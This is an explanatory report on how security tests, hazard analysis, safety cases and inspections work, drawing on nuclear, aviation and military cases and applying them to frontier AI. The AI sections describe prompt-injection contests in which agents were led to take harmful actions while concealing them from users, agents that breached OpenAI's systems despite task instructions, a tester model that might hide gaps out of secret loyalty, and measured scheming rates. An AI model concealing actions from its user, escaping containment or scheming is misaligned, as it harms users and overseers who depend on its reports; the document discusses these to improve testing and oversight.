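Two failures in 33 exercises is a rate of 6%, but with so few exercises the true rate could be as high as 18% (the 95% upper bound). Eight exercises were ineffective from 2018 to 2025, with no more than two in any year. The NRC rated the resulting findings as having very low security significance, which is surprising given that the defence had failed.

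Plants did much worse in an earlier version of the programme. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*, 27 of the 57 plants tested by 1998 could not stop the mock attackers, even though their owners had strengthened security beforehand. The improvement since then may be due to better security, easier exercises or both. The two figures are also hard to compare directly because the older one counts plants and the newer one counts single exercises.

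After 2028, the NRC plans to watch one exercise that each plant runs for itself. This would reduce the burden on plants, and the NRC hopes they will find their own weaknesses. But it would also give the defenders more control over the test.

### How exercises go wrong

At the Y-12 site in Tennessee, which stores highly enriched uranium and makes parts for nuclear weapons, the guard contractor helped plan the tests of its own guards. On 26 June 2003, the guards defeated mock attackers in all four scenarios. The site manager became suspicious because computer simulations had predicted that the guards would decisively lose two. *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004), a report by the US Department of Energy's Office of Inspector General, found that two of the participating guards had watched the simulations the day before the test. The inspectors concluded that the results were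 unreliable. The department had wanted realistic data for the site's security plan, so a false pass could have left gaps in the plan.

The inspectors interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors, several of whom described cheating that went back to the mid-1980s. They said that managers had told guards which building and wall the attackers would target, kept extra armed guards in reserve, and swapped in the best-prepared people. They also said that some guards had disabled the sensors that register a simulated hit. The inspectors found these accounts credible but had no documents to confirm them, and two employees accused of involvement denied it.

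In The Vindicator's *Probe finds guards cheated in nuke plant terrorism drills*, a senior vice-president of Wackenhut, the contractor, said that the two guards were supervisors filling in for absent colleagues, and that those colleagues had reviewed the same material two weeks earlier. This is a poor defence because it implies that other supervisors had also seen the plans. POGO, a watchdog group, later complained that Wackenhut had kept its contract and continued to test itself.

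In July 2012, three peace activists, including an 82-year-old nun, reached the outside of Y-12's uranium storage building. Later that year, the DOE Office of Inspector General found that officers of the guard force had received a written test of guards' knowledge in advance. The site's operator had forwarded the test to a guard-force manager for comment.

Organisers can also spoil an exercise by changing the rules when they dislike the result. Millennium Challenge 2002 was a US military war game that cost about $250 million. The opposing commander, retired Marine general Paul Van Riper, sank 16 American ships in a simulated surprise attack. The organisers put the ships back into play and later restricted what Van Riper's forces could do. He gave up command in protest. Reviving the fleet was reasonable, since thousands of troops still had training to complete. The restrictions are much harder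 to defend, because an American victory under them could not show that the American plan worked.

### Tests without warning

Undercover tests avoid some of these problems because the defenders do not know they are being tested. In 2015 ABC News reported that investigators posing as passengers had carried banned items through US airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 tests. In one test, an alarm sounded, but a screener still missed a fake explosive in the search that followed. CBS 58's *TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons* adds that the tests took place at dozens of airports and that government officials confirmed the figure to CNN.

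The 96% failure rate is not the chance that a real attacker would succeed, because the investigators did not risk prison if a screener caught them and so had less reason to look nervous. Fear of getting caught may also deter some attackers. But so many failures leave little doubt that the checkpoints had a serious weakness.

Earlier tests had not always led to improvement. Roth (2015), the inspector general whose office ran the tests, told Congress that checked-baggage screening was no better in 2014 than in 2009, despite more than $550 million of spending. The Transportation Security Administration, which runs the checkpoints, also had no process for finding out why its equipment failed tests. Officials reacted faster this time. According to Roth, the head of the Department of Homeland Security summoned the agency's leaders within 24 hours of receiving the preliminary results.

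In a later round, the failure rate was still about 80%, according to an unnamed source quoted in International Airport Review's *'Disturbing' TSA failures laid bare in undercover test*. If the two rounds were comparable, screening had improved but remained poor.

### How realistic the attacker is

The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, pays for red teams to attack military networks, often during larger exercises. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)*, which covers fiscal year 2023, reports that the outer defences at most of the commands it assessed were effective, but that the teams generally succeeded once they got inside. DOT&E also warned that a persistent adversary is highly likely to get through any outer defence eventually.

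Ordinary exercises last only one or two weeks, which makes the outer defences look stronger than they would be against a patient spy. DOT&E therefore also runs long campaigns, which give teams time to explore a network quietly and pass the access they gain to teams in later exercises.

DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes more than 70 assessments, including six long campaigns and nine attempts to get physically into secure buildings. The physical teams found ways into networks at several facilities, while the cyber teams were finding it harder to gain and keep access. That difficulty may reflect better defences, but it may also reflect limits on the teams themselves. DOT&E said that they needed more resources, and had reported in 2023 that they were understaffed and had lost many of their most experienced people.

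A red team may fail to breach a system because the defence is strong or because the red team is weak. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessments* described in 2019 a widening capability gap between the Pentagon's red teams and the states they were imitating. Commanders also limit how realistic exercises are. In 2025 they generally allowed only low-impact simulated damage, because serious disruption would have interfered with training.

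DOT&E passes its findings to the owners of each network and often helps with repairs. In some exercises attackers and defenders work together, so that the owners can fix a flaw almost as soon as the attackers find it. DOT&E reports that commands almost always do better in their next assessment. This is encouraging evidence that exercises improve defences, although DOT&E is judging its own programme, and some commands may have learned only how to stop its teams.

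### What AI developers call red teaming

AI developers use the term for three activities that provide evidence about different things.

| What the team tests | Question it answers | What usually stops the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| The model's refusals and resistance to manipulation | Can someone make the model do what it should not? | Training and filters |
| The company's security | Can someone steal or alter weights, code or research? | Network controls, guards and vetted staff |
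| The staff's response | Will people notice an attack, decide what to do and act in time? | On-call staff and managers |

A model that refuses every dangerous request may still run on a poorly protected server. A company that reports "extensive red teaming" should therefore specify whether it tested the model's refusals, the server's security, or both.

In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack filters designed to stop its Claude model from answering dangerous questions about chemical weapons. Over about a week, four of the 339 participants got through all eight levels of the challenge, one of them with a single technique that worked on every level. In an earlier test, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking a prototype, and none found a single technique that made it answer all ten forbidden questions. The version in the public test was newer and refused fewer harmless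 questions, so the difference in results may be partly due to the system rather than the people attacking it.

Public contests have also tested whether outsiders can turn an AI agent against its user. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest in which participants attempted about 1.8 million attacks on 22 agents, and more than 60,000 succeeded. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later contest that tested 13 models in 41 scenarios. Each participant controlled one piece of outside material the agent would read, such as an email or a web page. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took a specified harmful action and its final answer gave the user no hint of it.

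The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced both. Even if each attempt had only an independent 0.5% chance of success, a persistent attacker who made 200 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

Successes kept rising in proportion to attempts until the contest ended, so participants had not run out of attacks that worked. A few skilled people accounted for a disproportionate share of the successes, so an expert could probably beat the average success rate.

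In other ways the contest was easier than a real attack. Participants could see the agent's previous conversation and knew which action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks. That claim seems too strong, since more skilled attackers might do better even in a single turn. A real attacker could also adapt over several exchanges with the agent, which the contest did not allow.

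Several of the companies whose models were tested helped design and sponsor the contest. But outsiders carried out the attacks, and the organisers hid the models' names from them. Each company received the attacks on its own models, while the British and American government AI institutes received the full set. No rule required the companies to fix anything.

**Attacks on the company.** Since at least March 2025, OpenAI has used an outside firm, SpecterOps, to simulate attacks on its corporate, cloud and production systems. It has not published how many of these attacks succeeded. The most revealing public evidence about its defences comes from an unplanned attack, the Hugging Face incident of July 2026.

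OpenAI's technical report on that incident sets out a plan for AI agents to test its research systems continuously. The agents would look for flaws in software, shared services and network settings, and separate automated probes would check that controls still worked. OpenAI published the plan in August 2026 without results, while its existing red teams were carrying out the initial assessments and the more autonomous version was still under development.

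Speed is the main argument for the plan. In Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI's security staff predict that attackers will soon use groups of agents deliberately. If a human team ran the exercise once a year, such a group would have months to find a new gap.

An agent built by OpenAI may be a realistic attacker, although it is not an independent tester. If the danger is that a particular model will escape, a copy of that model is likely to try many of the same routes. The copy might also have a reason to hide a security gap, for example if it has a secret loyalty. OpenAI could guard against this by adding other companies' models and human teams, and by planting known flaws to see which ones the agents report.

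The testing agents would also need close containment, because OpenAI would be asking them to attack its own systems. Agents may find flaws faster than people can repair them. OpenAI's security staff recommend letting agents write the repairs too, but people would still have to review them.

In a tabletop exercise, people talk through how they would respond to an imaginary emergency. CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, ran two on AI incidents in 2024 with officials and company staff. The second simulated an attack on AI systems used in financial services. In January 2025 CISA published a playbook based on the exercises. The playbook explains how companies and the government should share information during an incident, but it does not score how well any company responded in the exercises.

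In fiscal year 2025, the Pentagon ran a similar game about decisions during a cyberattack. According to DOT&E, the command responsible for network defence used the results to improve its guidance for decision-makers and identify gaps in training and planning.

Talking through an emergency can reveal confusion about who is in charge, but it does not test the equipment. An unannounced drill that required staff to stop a harmless run might have exposed the faulty automatic shutdown that delayed OpenAI's staff in September 2026. Such drills are cheap, and a company could publish how long each one took without helping attackers.

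### What the results prove

A successful attack proves that a weakness exists under the conditions of the test. The organisation then has to work out whether a real attacker could create the same conditions. A single working route into the weight storage is enough to justify a repair.

Failed attacks support only a narrow conclusion. By the rule of three, 300 failures in a row put the upper bound on the success rate at about 1%, but only for attacks like those the team tried. They give no bound for a better team, or for the same team after it has studied the defence. Likewise, a nuclear plant that wins its exercise has shown that it can defeat the design-basis threat in that scenario, but not that it could defeat a larger force.

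Research on AI defences shows how much test results can change when attackers adapt. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) examined 12 published defences, most of which had stopped nearly every attack in their original tests. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The original tests were accurate for the attacks they used, but they were a badly misleading measure of overall security.

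A developer that reports no successful attacks should therefore explain who attacked, how long they had, what access they started with and whether they could change their approach after failing. Old attacks also become less useful as tests once developers have trained models to resist them, so a good score on last year's attacks may be no more informative than the Y-12 guards' victories were.

### The charge that red teaming is for show

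In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Michael Feffer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University found that AI companies used "red teaming" for exercises with very different aims, testers and methods. They warned that treating it as a cure for every risk came close to security theatre, meaning measures that reassure people without protecting them. A company can choose friendly testers, give them a few days, exclude its weakest systems and publish only the favourable results. It can also discount what the testers report, as OpenAI did with its testers' doubts about the GPT-4o update.

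Defenders of red-teaming can point to the thousands of successful attacks in public contests, which revealed real weaknesses and gave developers examples to study. A flawed exercise may also be better than none, as long as nobody treats a pass as proof of safety. The Pentagon's experience suggests that repeated exercises can improve defences when a system's owners have to deal with the findings.

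Companies also argue that publishing results would help attackers. This justifies withholding the details of a flaw, but not all the results. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission withholds the details of plants' weaknesses but publishes how many exercises it ran and how many the defenders failed. AI developers could do the same for simulated attacks on their own security, and also publish how long each repair took and whether a second test confirmed that it worked.

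A red-team exercise is hardest to defend when no result could have changed the company's plans. Before an exercise begins, the developer could commit in writing to delay a release or stop an internal run if the exercise produces certain findings, and let someone outside the product team decide whether it has. This would make a bad result much harder to explain away.

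## Hazard analysis and safety cases

Red teams look for weaknesses that an attacker could exploit, but many disasters happen without one. Engineers use hazard analysis to find and reduce the dangers that cause these disasters, and a safety case to argue that they have reduced those dangers enough.

### The American method

*System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, is the US Department of Defense's standard procedure for hazard analysis. Engineers start by listing hazards, which are conditions that could lead to an accident. They consider the system's whole life, from first tests to disposal, as well as past accidents with similar equipment. Each hazard goes into a tracking log, which the programme keeps up to date for as long as the system exists.

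The engineers then rate each hazard's severity and probability. The worst of the four severity categories, Catastrophic, covers any accident that could kill someone or cost at least $10 million. Probability runs from Frequent down to Improbable, which generally means less than one in a million, with a separate level for hazards that no longer exist. A matrix combines the two ratings into a risk level of High, Serious, Medium or Low. For example, if a fuel leak could destroy an aircraft, and engineers think this is unlikely but possible during the aircraft's life, the hazard is Catastrophic and Remote, which the matrix ranks as Serious. A Catastrophic hazard never ranks below Medium unless engineers eliminate it.

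The probability rating depends on whether engineers are assessing a single item or a whole fleet, so the standard describes each probability level for both. This distinction would matter a great deal for AI, because a failure that is improbable in any one conversation may still happen every day across all of a model's users.

Remedies are also ranked, from best to worst: designs that remove the hazard, design changes that make an accident less likely or less severe, safety devices, alarms, and lastly warning signs, procedures, training and protective clothing. Programmes should avoid relying on the last group alone for hazards in the two worst severity categories. An instruction telling an AI agent to stay within its task belongs in the last group, and in the Hugging Face incident such an instruction did not stop the agents.

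Once the programme has checked that its remedies work, an authorised official must formally accept the remaining risk before anyone uses the equipment. For Serious and High risks, a representative of the people who will face the danger must agree first. If later accidents show that the risk is greater than the engineers thought, an official must decide again whether to accept it. AI developers have no obvious equivalent of the users' representative, because a catastrophe would mostly harm members of the public who never chose to use the model.

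The matrix would also need a longer severity scale. Its top category starts at a single death, so it covers both a fatal crash and a pandemic. The standard lets programmes define their own categories with approval.

### Why software gets no failure probability

Engineers can estimate how often a type of valve sticks from records of past failures. They can rarely do this for software, because it is usually specific to one application. According to the standard, finding the probability that a single software function will fail is "difficult at best" and cannot rest on historical data.

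Under the standard, how thoroughly the programme must analyse and test the software therefore depends on how severe an accident could be and how much control the software has over the hardware. The table shows the work required when a failure could kill someone. The standard gives no AI examples, so those in the second column are illustrative.

| Software's control | Possible AI example | Required work |
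|---|---|---|
| Autonomous: nothing can reliably step in before an accident | A model that adjusts a power grid within milliseconds | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code; in-depth safety testing |
| Semi-autonomous: independent safeguards have time to step in | A model that runs a chemical plant with a separate emergency shutdown | The same |
| Redundant: someone or something else must complete each command, and there are several independent safeguards | A model whose commands to the plant wait for an operator | Analysis of requirements, architecture and design; in-depth safety testing |
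| Influential: people may use its information in decisions | A model that summarises maintenance records | Analysis of requirements and architecture; in-depth safety testing |
| No safety impact | A model that drafts recruitment leaflets | None |

*MIL-STD-882E* (Smith, 2012), a conference presentation on the standard, explains that the programme must then check whether it has completed this work. If the work in the top two rows is incomplete, the programme must record the software's contribution to the risk as High. The manager must then either pay for the missing work or prepare a formal risk assessment for someone to accept.

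This approach suits general-purpose AI in one respect, because the standard rates the job and the same model could appear in any row of the table depending on its job. But the required work is much harder to transfer, because reviewers cannot read a model's weights as they read code. A developer could analyse the software around the model and test the model's behaviour, but could not complete the analysis that the top two rows require for the model itself. Under the standard, the developer would have to accept a High risk openly or give the model less control.

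MIL-STD-882E predates modern AI. In 2023, a speaker at a conference of NDIA, a US defence industry association, noted that the standard contained no guidance on AI or machine learning and was under revision. According to NDIA slides, a working group's options in 2024 included revising the standard, adopting one from outside government and cancelling it. The Department of the Air Force (2026) still referred to MIL-STD-882E in a safety rule dated 1 May 2026.

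### The British safety case

British defence projects also analyse hazards, but they must build the results into an argument called a safety case. The rules are in Defence Standard 00-056, whose first part is the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023). *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), the ministry's guide for project teams, quotes the standard's definition of a safety case, which calls for a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment.

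A safety case consists of a claim, an argument and evidence. The claim might be that a helicopter is safe to fly from a ship at night. The argument explains why the evidence, such as test results and maintenance records, is enough to support the claim. The same evidence might not support a claim about flying in the desert.

To justify calling a system safe, the project must show that each risk is tolerable and "as low as reasonably practicable", a phrase from British safety law. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* explains that those responsible may stop reducing a risk once the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

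Under the guide, teams should begin the safety case while the system is still a concept, and update it before user trials, before production and before entry into service. A team may sometimes go ahead with gaps in the evidence if it restricts how people use the equipment. It then has to consider how users will learn of the restrictions, who will enforce them, and whether the restrictions could interact dangerously.

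### A short AI example

Suppose a developer wants an agent to fix faults in its payroll software for three months. The main hazard is that the agent might alter the live payroll system without permission. In its safety case, the developer claims that the chance of this happening during the three months is below 1%.

| Argument | Evidence it needs | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot reach the live system | The network settings actually in force; failed attempts by people and other models to get through; proof that the agent cannot change the settings | A shared service that connects the agent to the live system |
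| A person would catch an unauthorised change before it went live | The share of planted bad changes that reviewers caught on busy days; proof that the live system rejects unapproved changes | Reviewers who rely on tests that the agent wrote |

If each safeguard failed one time in ten, independently of the other, both would fail together one time in 100. That would only just reach the 1% limit, so at least one safeguard would have to fail less often. An administrator account that controlled both the network settings and the approval system would be a common cause of failure, and would make 1% far too low an estimate. Writing the arguments side by side makes such a common cause easier to notice.

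The case covers only this job. It would not show that the agent keeps salaries confidential, and the developer would have to revise it if the agent gained a new tool or the company replaced the underlying model.

### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in mid-air. Haddon-Cave (2013), in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, recounts that the first warnings came within 90 seconds of the end of refuelling, and that the aircraft exploded about six minutes later. All 14 people on board died. The fire was in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic extinguisher.

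The Ministry of Defence asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, to examine the wider causes of the loss of RAF Nimrod XV230. His report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), concluded that fuel had met a very hot pipe. The most likely source of the fuel was an overflow during refuelling. This is an inference, because most of the wreckage disappeared before investigators could study it, but British and American accident investigators confirmed the main findings of the RAF's own inquiry. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces the Review's summary, which traces the danger to design decisions in about 1969, 1979 and 1989.

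The Nimrod had a safety case, completed the year before. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the Review, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. BAE Systems, the successor to the aircraft's manufacturer, carried out the first two phases. A Ministry of Defence team carried out the third, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser.

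The Review found serious faults at all three organisations. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", including Hazard H73, the fire risk from the hot pipe. The company gave its customer the impression that the work was complete and deliberately did not reveal how much remained. The ministry's team did not read the reports carefully and later rated H73 "Tolerable". QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports.

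BAE Systems responded that "the cause of the accident will never finally be determined", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash [includes company responses]*. This does not answer the criticism that the company left hazards unassessed, though it may be true of the exact source of the fuel. QinetiQ promised to learn from the report.

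These faults reflected a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. The record was weaker evidence than it looked because many of the safe flights had taken place under different conditions. The permanent equipment for mid-air refuelling dated only from about 1989, and the RAF flew the aircraft much harder from the late 1990s. A hot-air duct had also burst in another Nimrod in November 2004, which the Review said should have been a wake-up call.

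Haddon-Cave believed that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss. He knew by then where the fire had started, but the safety case left so many hazards unresolved that it was plainly unfinished, even without hindsight.

### What the Review wanted to change

*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) lists a dozen similar problems in military safety cases generally. Many documents were long and obscure, and gave trivial hazards as much attention as deadly ones. Outside consultants wrote them without input from the people who flew and repaired the equipment. At RAF Kinloss, the Nimrods' home base, very few people knew that the safety case existed. Auditors checked compliance with the procedure, but seldom whether the argument was right. A public inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash had already heard many of the same complaints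 about the railways.

The *Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) made 84 recommendations. It recommended that the armed forces write safety cases themselves and keep them short, with front-line crews and mechanics taking a major part. Each type of aircraft would have a single safety case throughout its life, backed by one register of risks. Haddon-Cave also wanted to rename safety cases "Risk Cases", because people who set out to prove an aircraft safe tend to conclude that it is. He reported that the government had accepted 80 of the recommendations, including one for an independent airworthiness authority.

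His 2017 speech describes the Nimrod safety case as entirely outsourced, which leaves out the ministry's part. The ministry's team was responsible for the "Tolerable" rating, so writing safety cases in-house would not alone have prevented the mistake. The team also needed an independent adviser who read the work and was prepared to reject it.

The new name did not last, and the ministry's 2024 guide still uses "Safety Case", but it contains some of the substance behind the change. Under the guide, a safety case should be in proportion to the risk, and reviews of older equipment should draw on accident records and even anecdotal evidence. Teams must also assess the safety cases of large systems with a "maturity tool", which could expose gaps or just add paperwork.

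### Proposals for frontier AI

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) is an early, detailed proposal to adopt the method. The developer would write a safety case before a major decision, such as releasing a model. An independent reviewer would check it, and the company's board or a regulator would decide. Everyone would have to assume the model was unsafe until the argument convinced them otherwise, which is the opposite of the assumption that undermined the Nimrod case.

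One illustrative safety case covers a trillion-parameter model that anyone with a free account can use. Its main argument is that the model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. Experts decide which abilities would be dangerous, and tests then check that the model does not have them. The case allows for a year of improvements in the tools and prompts that people use with the model, and for extra training that uses up to 10% of the original computing power. Beyond either limit, the developer must write a new case.

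The illustration defines an unacceptable risk as a one-in-ten-million or greater chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. A record of safe operation could not establish a risk below that threshold, because by the rule of three it would take about 30 million years without such an event. The safety case would therefore depend almost entirely on the argument that the tests covered the right abilities and that the model could not do more than it showed in testing.

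Arguments that a model is incapable of causing serious harm also stop working as models improve. The developer of a model as good at hacking as OpenAI's Astra would have to argue that its safeguards work or that the model will not misuse its abilities. Buhl and colleagues acknowledged that nobody yet knew how to make either argument reliably for highly capable systems.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both written safety cases into their safety policies, and in 2024 Anthropic published sketches of what parts of a safety case might contain. Developers also publish system cards, which describe a model's tests and safeguards at release and may contain much of the evidence that a safety case needs. But as Buhl and colleagues stress, a collection of relevant information is not a safety case without an explanation of why the information is sufficient. In its 2026 report on agents at Anthropic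 and three other companies, METR did reason from evidence to a conclusion about risk, but METR is an outside evaluator, not one of the companies responsible for the models.

### The safety engineers' critique

In March 2026, three researchers from the University of York, a centre of safety-case research, argued in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI researchers had adopted the term "safety case" without enough of the method. Their main complaint is that AI safety cases concentrate on the decision to release a finished model, and tend to argue that it is safe because testers found nothing wrong at the end. An aircraft engine, by contrast, is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and tests such as firing birds into it are only part of the argument for its safety.

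The York researchers want developers to start with hazards and record how each stage of development reduced them. A developer worried about chemical weapons might remove some material from the training data, then train the model to refuse related requests, then add filters. It would write down the danger that remained after each step, and someone would have to take responsibility for accepting it.

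They also found gaps in the reasoning of particular proposals. One proposal cites a model's failure on certain hacking tests as evidence that the model poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, but it doesn't explain why failing those tests rules out every new attack.

The critique is persuasive about AI safety cases in general but less so about Buhl and colleagues, who used release as their main example but said that safety cases could also inform decisions about training. Its remedy also faces a difficulty, because a careful record of design decisions is much weaker evidence when developers cannot predict what a change in training will do.

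The remaining risk may also be large. As an example of risk reduction, the York researchers cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, that cut scheming from over 10% to under 1%. Even after this improvement, 1% is 10,000 times the one-in-a-million level that MIL-STD-882E generally calls Improbable. If a named official had to accept such a risk, the decision would probably get more scrutiny than a percentage in a technical report.

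Other critics doubt the whole approach. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has argued that safety cases encourage bad habits of thought, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. The York researchers reply that building a good safety case involves collecting evidence about risk throughout development. Both have a point. Without an argument, readers have to guess whether the evidence is enough, but people whose job is to argue that a system is safe may stop looking for reasons why it is not.

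The York researchers' diagram begins with the goal that the AI system "does not lead to catastrophic impact". Haddon-Cave, drawing on earlier work from the same university, advised against claiming that a system is safe and preferred the claim that its risks are under control. The lower branches of the diagram do contain arguments for the claim he preferred. He also warned that such diagrams could become yards long and give people false confidence.

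A developer could guard against one-sided reasoning by paying somebody to attack the argument. Tim Kelly, another York researcher, warned in 2008 that safety cases need people skilled at challenging them as well as people skilled at writing them. Some AI researchers have proposed reviewing a "risk case" alongside each safety case. The York critique objects that Haddon-Cave meant risk cases to replace safety cases and that the Ministry of Defence rejected the idea. That history is a reason to choose a different name, but a weak argument against having someone challenge the safety case.

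### Whether safety cases prevent accidents

Buhl and colleagues report little empirical evidence that safety cases reduce accidents, citing work led by Ibrahim Habli, who later co-wrote the York critique. Most practitioners consider safety cases effective, but the people who write and review them are not neutral judges. The loss of the Nimrod shows that a bad safety case can fail to prevent a disaster, and may make one more likely by reassuring people. Studying such accidents cannot establish how often good safety cases succeed, because there is no accident to investigate when engineers remove a hazard early.

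Severe accidents are also too rare for a simple comparison of accident rates to show whether safety cases work. Suppose a fleet loses an aircraft to a technical fault once every 20 years on average, and safety cases halve that rate. The chance of a decade without a loss would rise from about 61% to 78%. A decade without a loss would therefore be likely either way, and even several such decades would be weak evidence that safety cases had helped.

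Governments rarely introduce safety cases without making other changes at the same time. After the Nimrod Review, Britain changed its approach to safety cases, but it also created a new airworthiness authority, gave named people new responsibilities and reformed accident investigations. Any later fall in accidents could be due to one of these other changes or to the retirement of old aircraft. Comparing Britain with the United States would not show whether safety cases reduce accidents either, because the two countries fly different aircraft on different missions and both analyse hazards.

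Researchers could test narrower claims much sooner. They could plant errors in safety cases, present the cases to some reviewers as structured arguments and to others as plain collections of evidence, and count how many errors each group finds. Developers could also compare each incident with the hazards they had listed beforehand. After the Hugging Face attack, for example, OpenAI could have disclosed whether anyone had listed the shared package server as a possible way out and, if so, who had accepted the risk.

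## Outside inspection and enforcement

A company that writes its own safety case usually controls most of the evidence for it. Armed forces and nuclear regulators therefore send their own people to check, and give them ways to penalise a company that falls short.

### Inspectors in factories and power plants

The Defense Contract Management Agency (DCMA) checks that the Pentagon's suppliers deliver what their contracts require. It posts staff inside the factories of major suppliers, where they watch critical steps, examine test records and decide whether to accept the finished product. When they find a fault, they send the company a corrective action request. The mildest kind covers mistakes that workers can fix on the spot, while the most serious can lead the government to suspend payments or end the contract.

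The government can also refuse delivery. In 2019 the US Air Force twice stopped accepting KC-46 tankers from Boeing after finding loose tools and other debris inside finished aircraft. Government inspectors at the plant had not prevented the problem, but Boeing had to search and clean its aircraft before it could deliver more.

The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, has posted resident inspectors at nuclear power plants since the late 1970s, usually at least two to a site. By regulation, the plant must give them the same immediate access that its regular employees have, and may not warn staff that an inspector is coming. Inspectors generally move on within seven years so that they do not get too close to the people they inspect.

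Inspectors make little difference if their agency is reluctant to act. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, leaking boric acid ate through about 15 centimetres of steel in the reactor's lid over several years, leaving only a thin inner lining. In late 2001, before anyone knew about the hole, NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant and inspect it for cracks by the end of the year. The agency instead let it run until February 2002. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that the agency had done so largely to spare the owner financial losses.

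The best evidence that inspections prevent harm comes from ordinary workplaces. California's safety agency randomly selects some companies in dangerous industries for inspection, and in 2012 David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared them with similar companies that were not selected. Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4%, with no detectable loss of jobs. But workplace injuries are common and visible, and it is still a matter of judgement whether inspections also prevent rare disasters or well-hidden thefts.

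### Why the Pentagon stopped trusting self-assessment

Since the end of 2017, the Pentagon has required contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified information to meet 110 security requirements. At first, the companies largely vouched for their own compliance. In 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general reported that contractors did not consistently meet the requirements, and found basic weaknesses such as poor passwords and missing multifactor authentication.

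A later court settlement shows how wrong a self-assessment can be. In January 2021 the defence contractor MORSECORP reported a score of 104 on the Pentagon's scale, which runs from −203 to 110. A consultant told the company in July 2022 that the true score was −142, but it did not correct the record until June 2023, three months after a government subpoena. In 2025 it paid $4.6 million to settle the case, according to the US Department of Justice. This case does not show how many other companies exaggerated their scores, but nobody could have detected the error from the reported score alone.

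The Pentagon announced its certification scheme, CMMC, in 2019 and began writing it into contracts in November 2025.

| CMMC level | Requirements | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 basic ones | The company itself, every year |
| 2 | All 110 | An accredited outside firm for most companies, every three years; the company itself for some contracts |
| 3 | The same 110 and 24 more, aimed at state-backed groups | DCMA's own assessors, every three years |

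The Pentagon estimated that about 76,600 companies would need an outside assessment at level 2, at a little over $100,000 each. If 100 assessment firms shared the work, each would have to complete about 255 a year. The scheme is too new to show whether certified companies lose fewer secrets.

At level 2, a contractor also chooses and pays its assessor, who may hesitate to fail a customer. An experiment that Esther Duflo and colleagues reported in 2013 suggests that this matters a great deal. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. In the experiment, some factories instead got a randomly assigned auditor paid from a central fund, and a second team repeated a sample of the readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

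### RAND's comparison of seven regimes

In the RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) looked for lessons for AI in arrangements like these. They reviewed the literature, interviewed experts from government, cybersecurity and the AI industry, and compared seven American security regimes in sectors including nuclear power, chemicals and health care.

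One study found that a security regime needs four elements: an organisation with the authority, money and expertise to run it, clear security requirements, a way to verify compliance, and a means of enforcement. Regimes that were weak in any of these had poorer compliance and more gaps in security. It also recommends keeping the requirements in proportion to the risk and consulting the companies that have to follow them.

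Recent American cases show the damage each kind of weakness does. Congress let the government's authority over security at high-risk chemical plants expire in July 2023. That stopped inspections, more than a third of which had found at least one gap. Verification was weak in health care, where the US health department's inspector general found in 2024 that federal audits of how hospitals and insurers protect medical data had covered only 8 of 180 requirements. At Davis-Besse, the NRC had clear rules and inspectors on site but was slow to enforce the rules.

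Mitch and colleagues set out four options for AI. The ratings are their own judgements, not measurements.

| Option | How it would work | Security | Likely compliance | Burden on companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | A new body in the Commerce Department inspects every high-risk developer and can suspend its operations | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Developers pass an outside assessment before selling to the government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
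| Industry certification | A consortium sets standards, arranges audits and publishes a list of certified companies | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Voluntary cooperation | The government offers intelligence, staff vetting and test attacks to companies that want them | Low | Low | Low |

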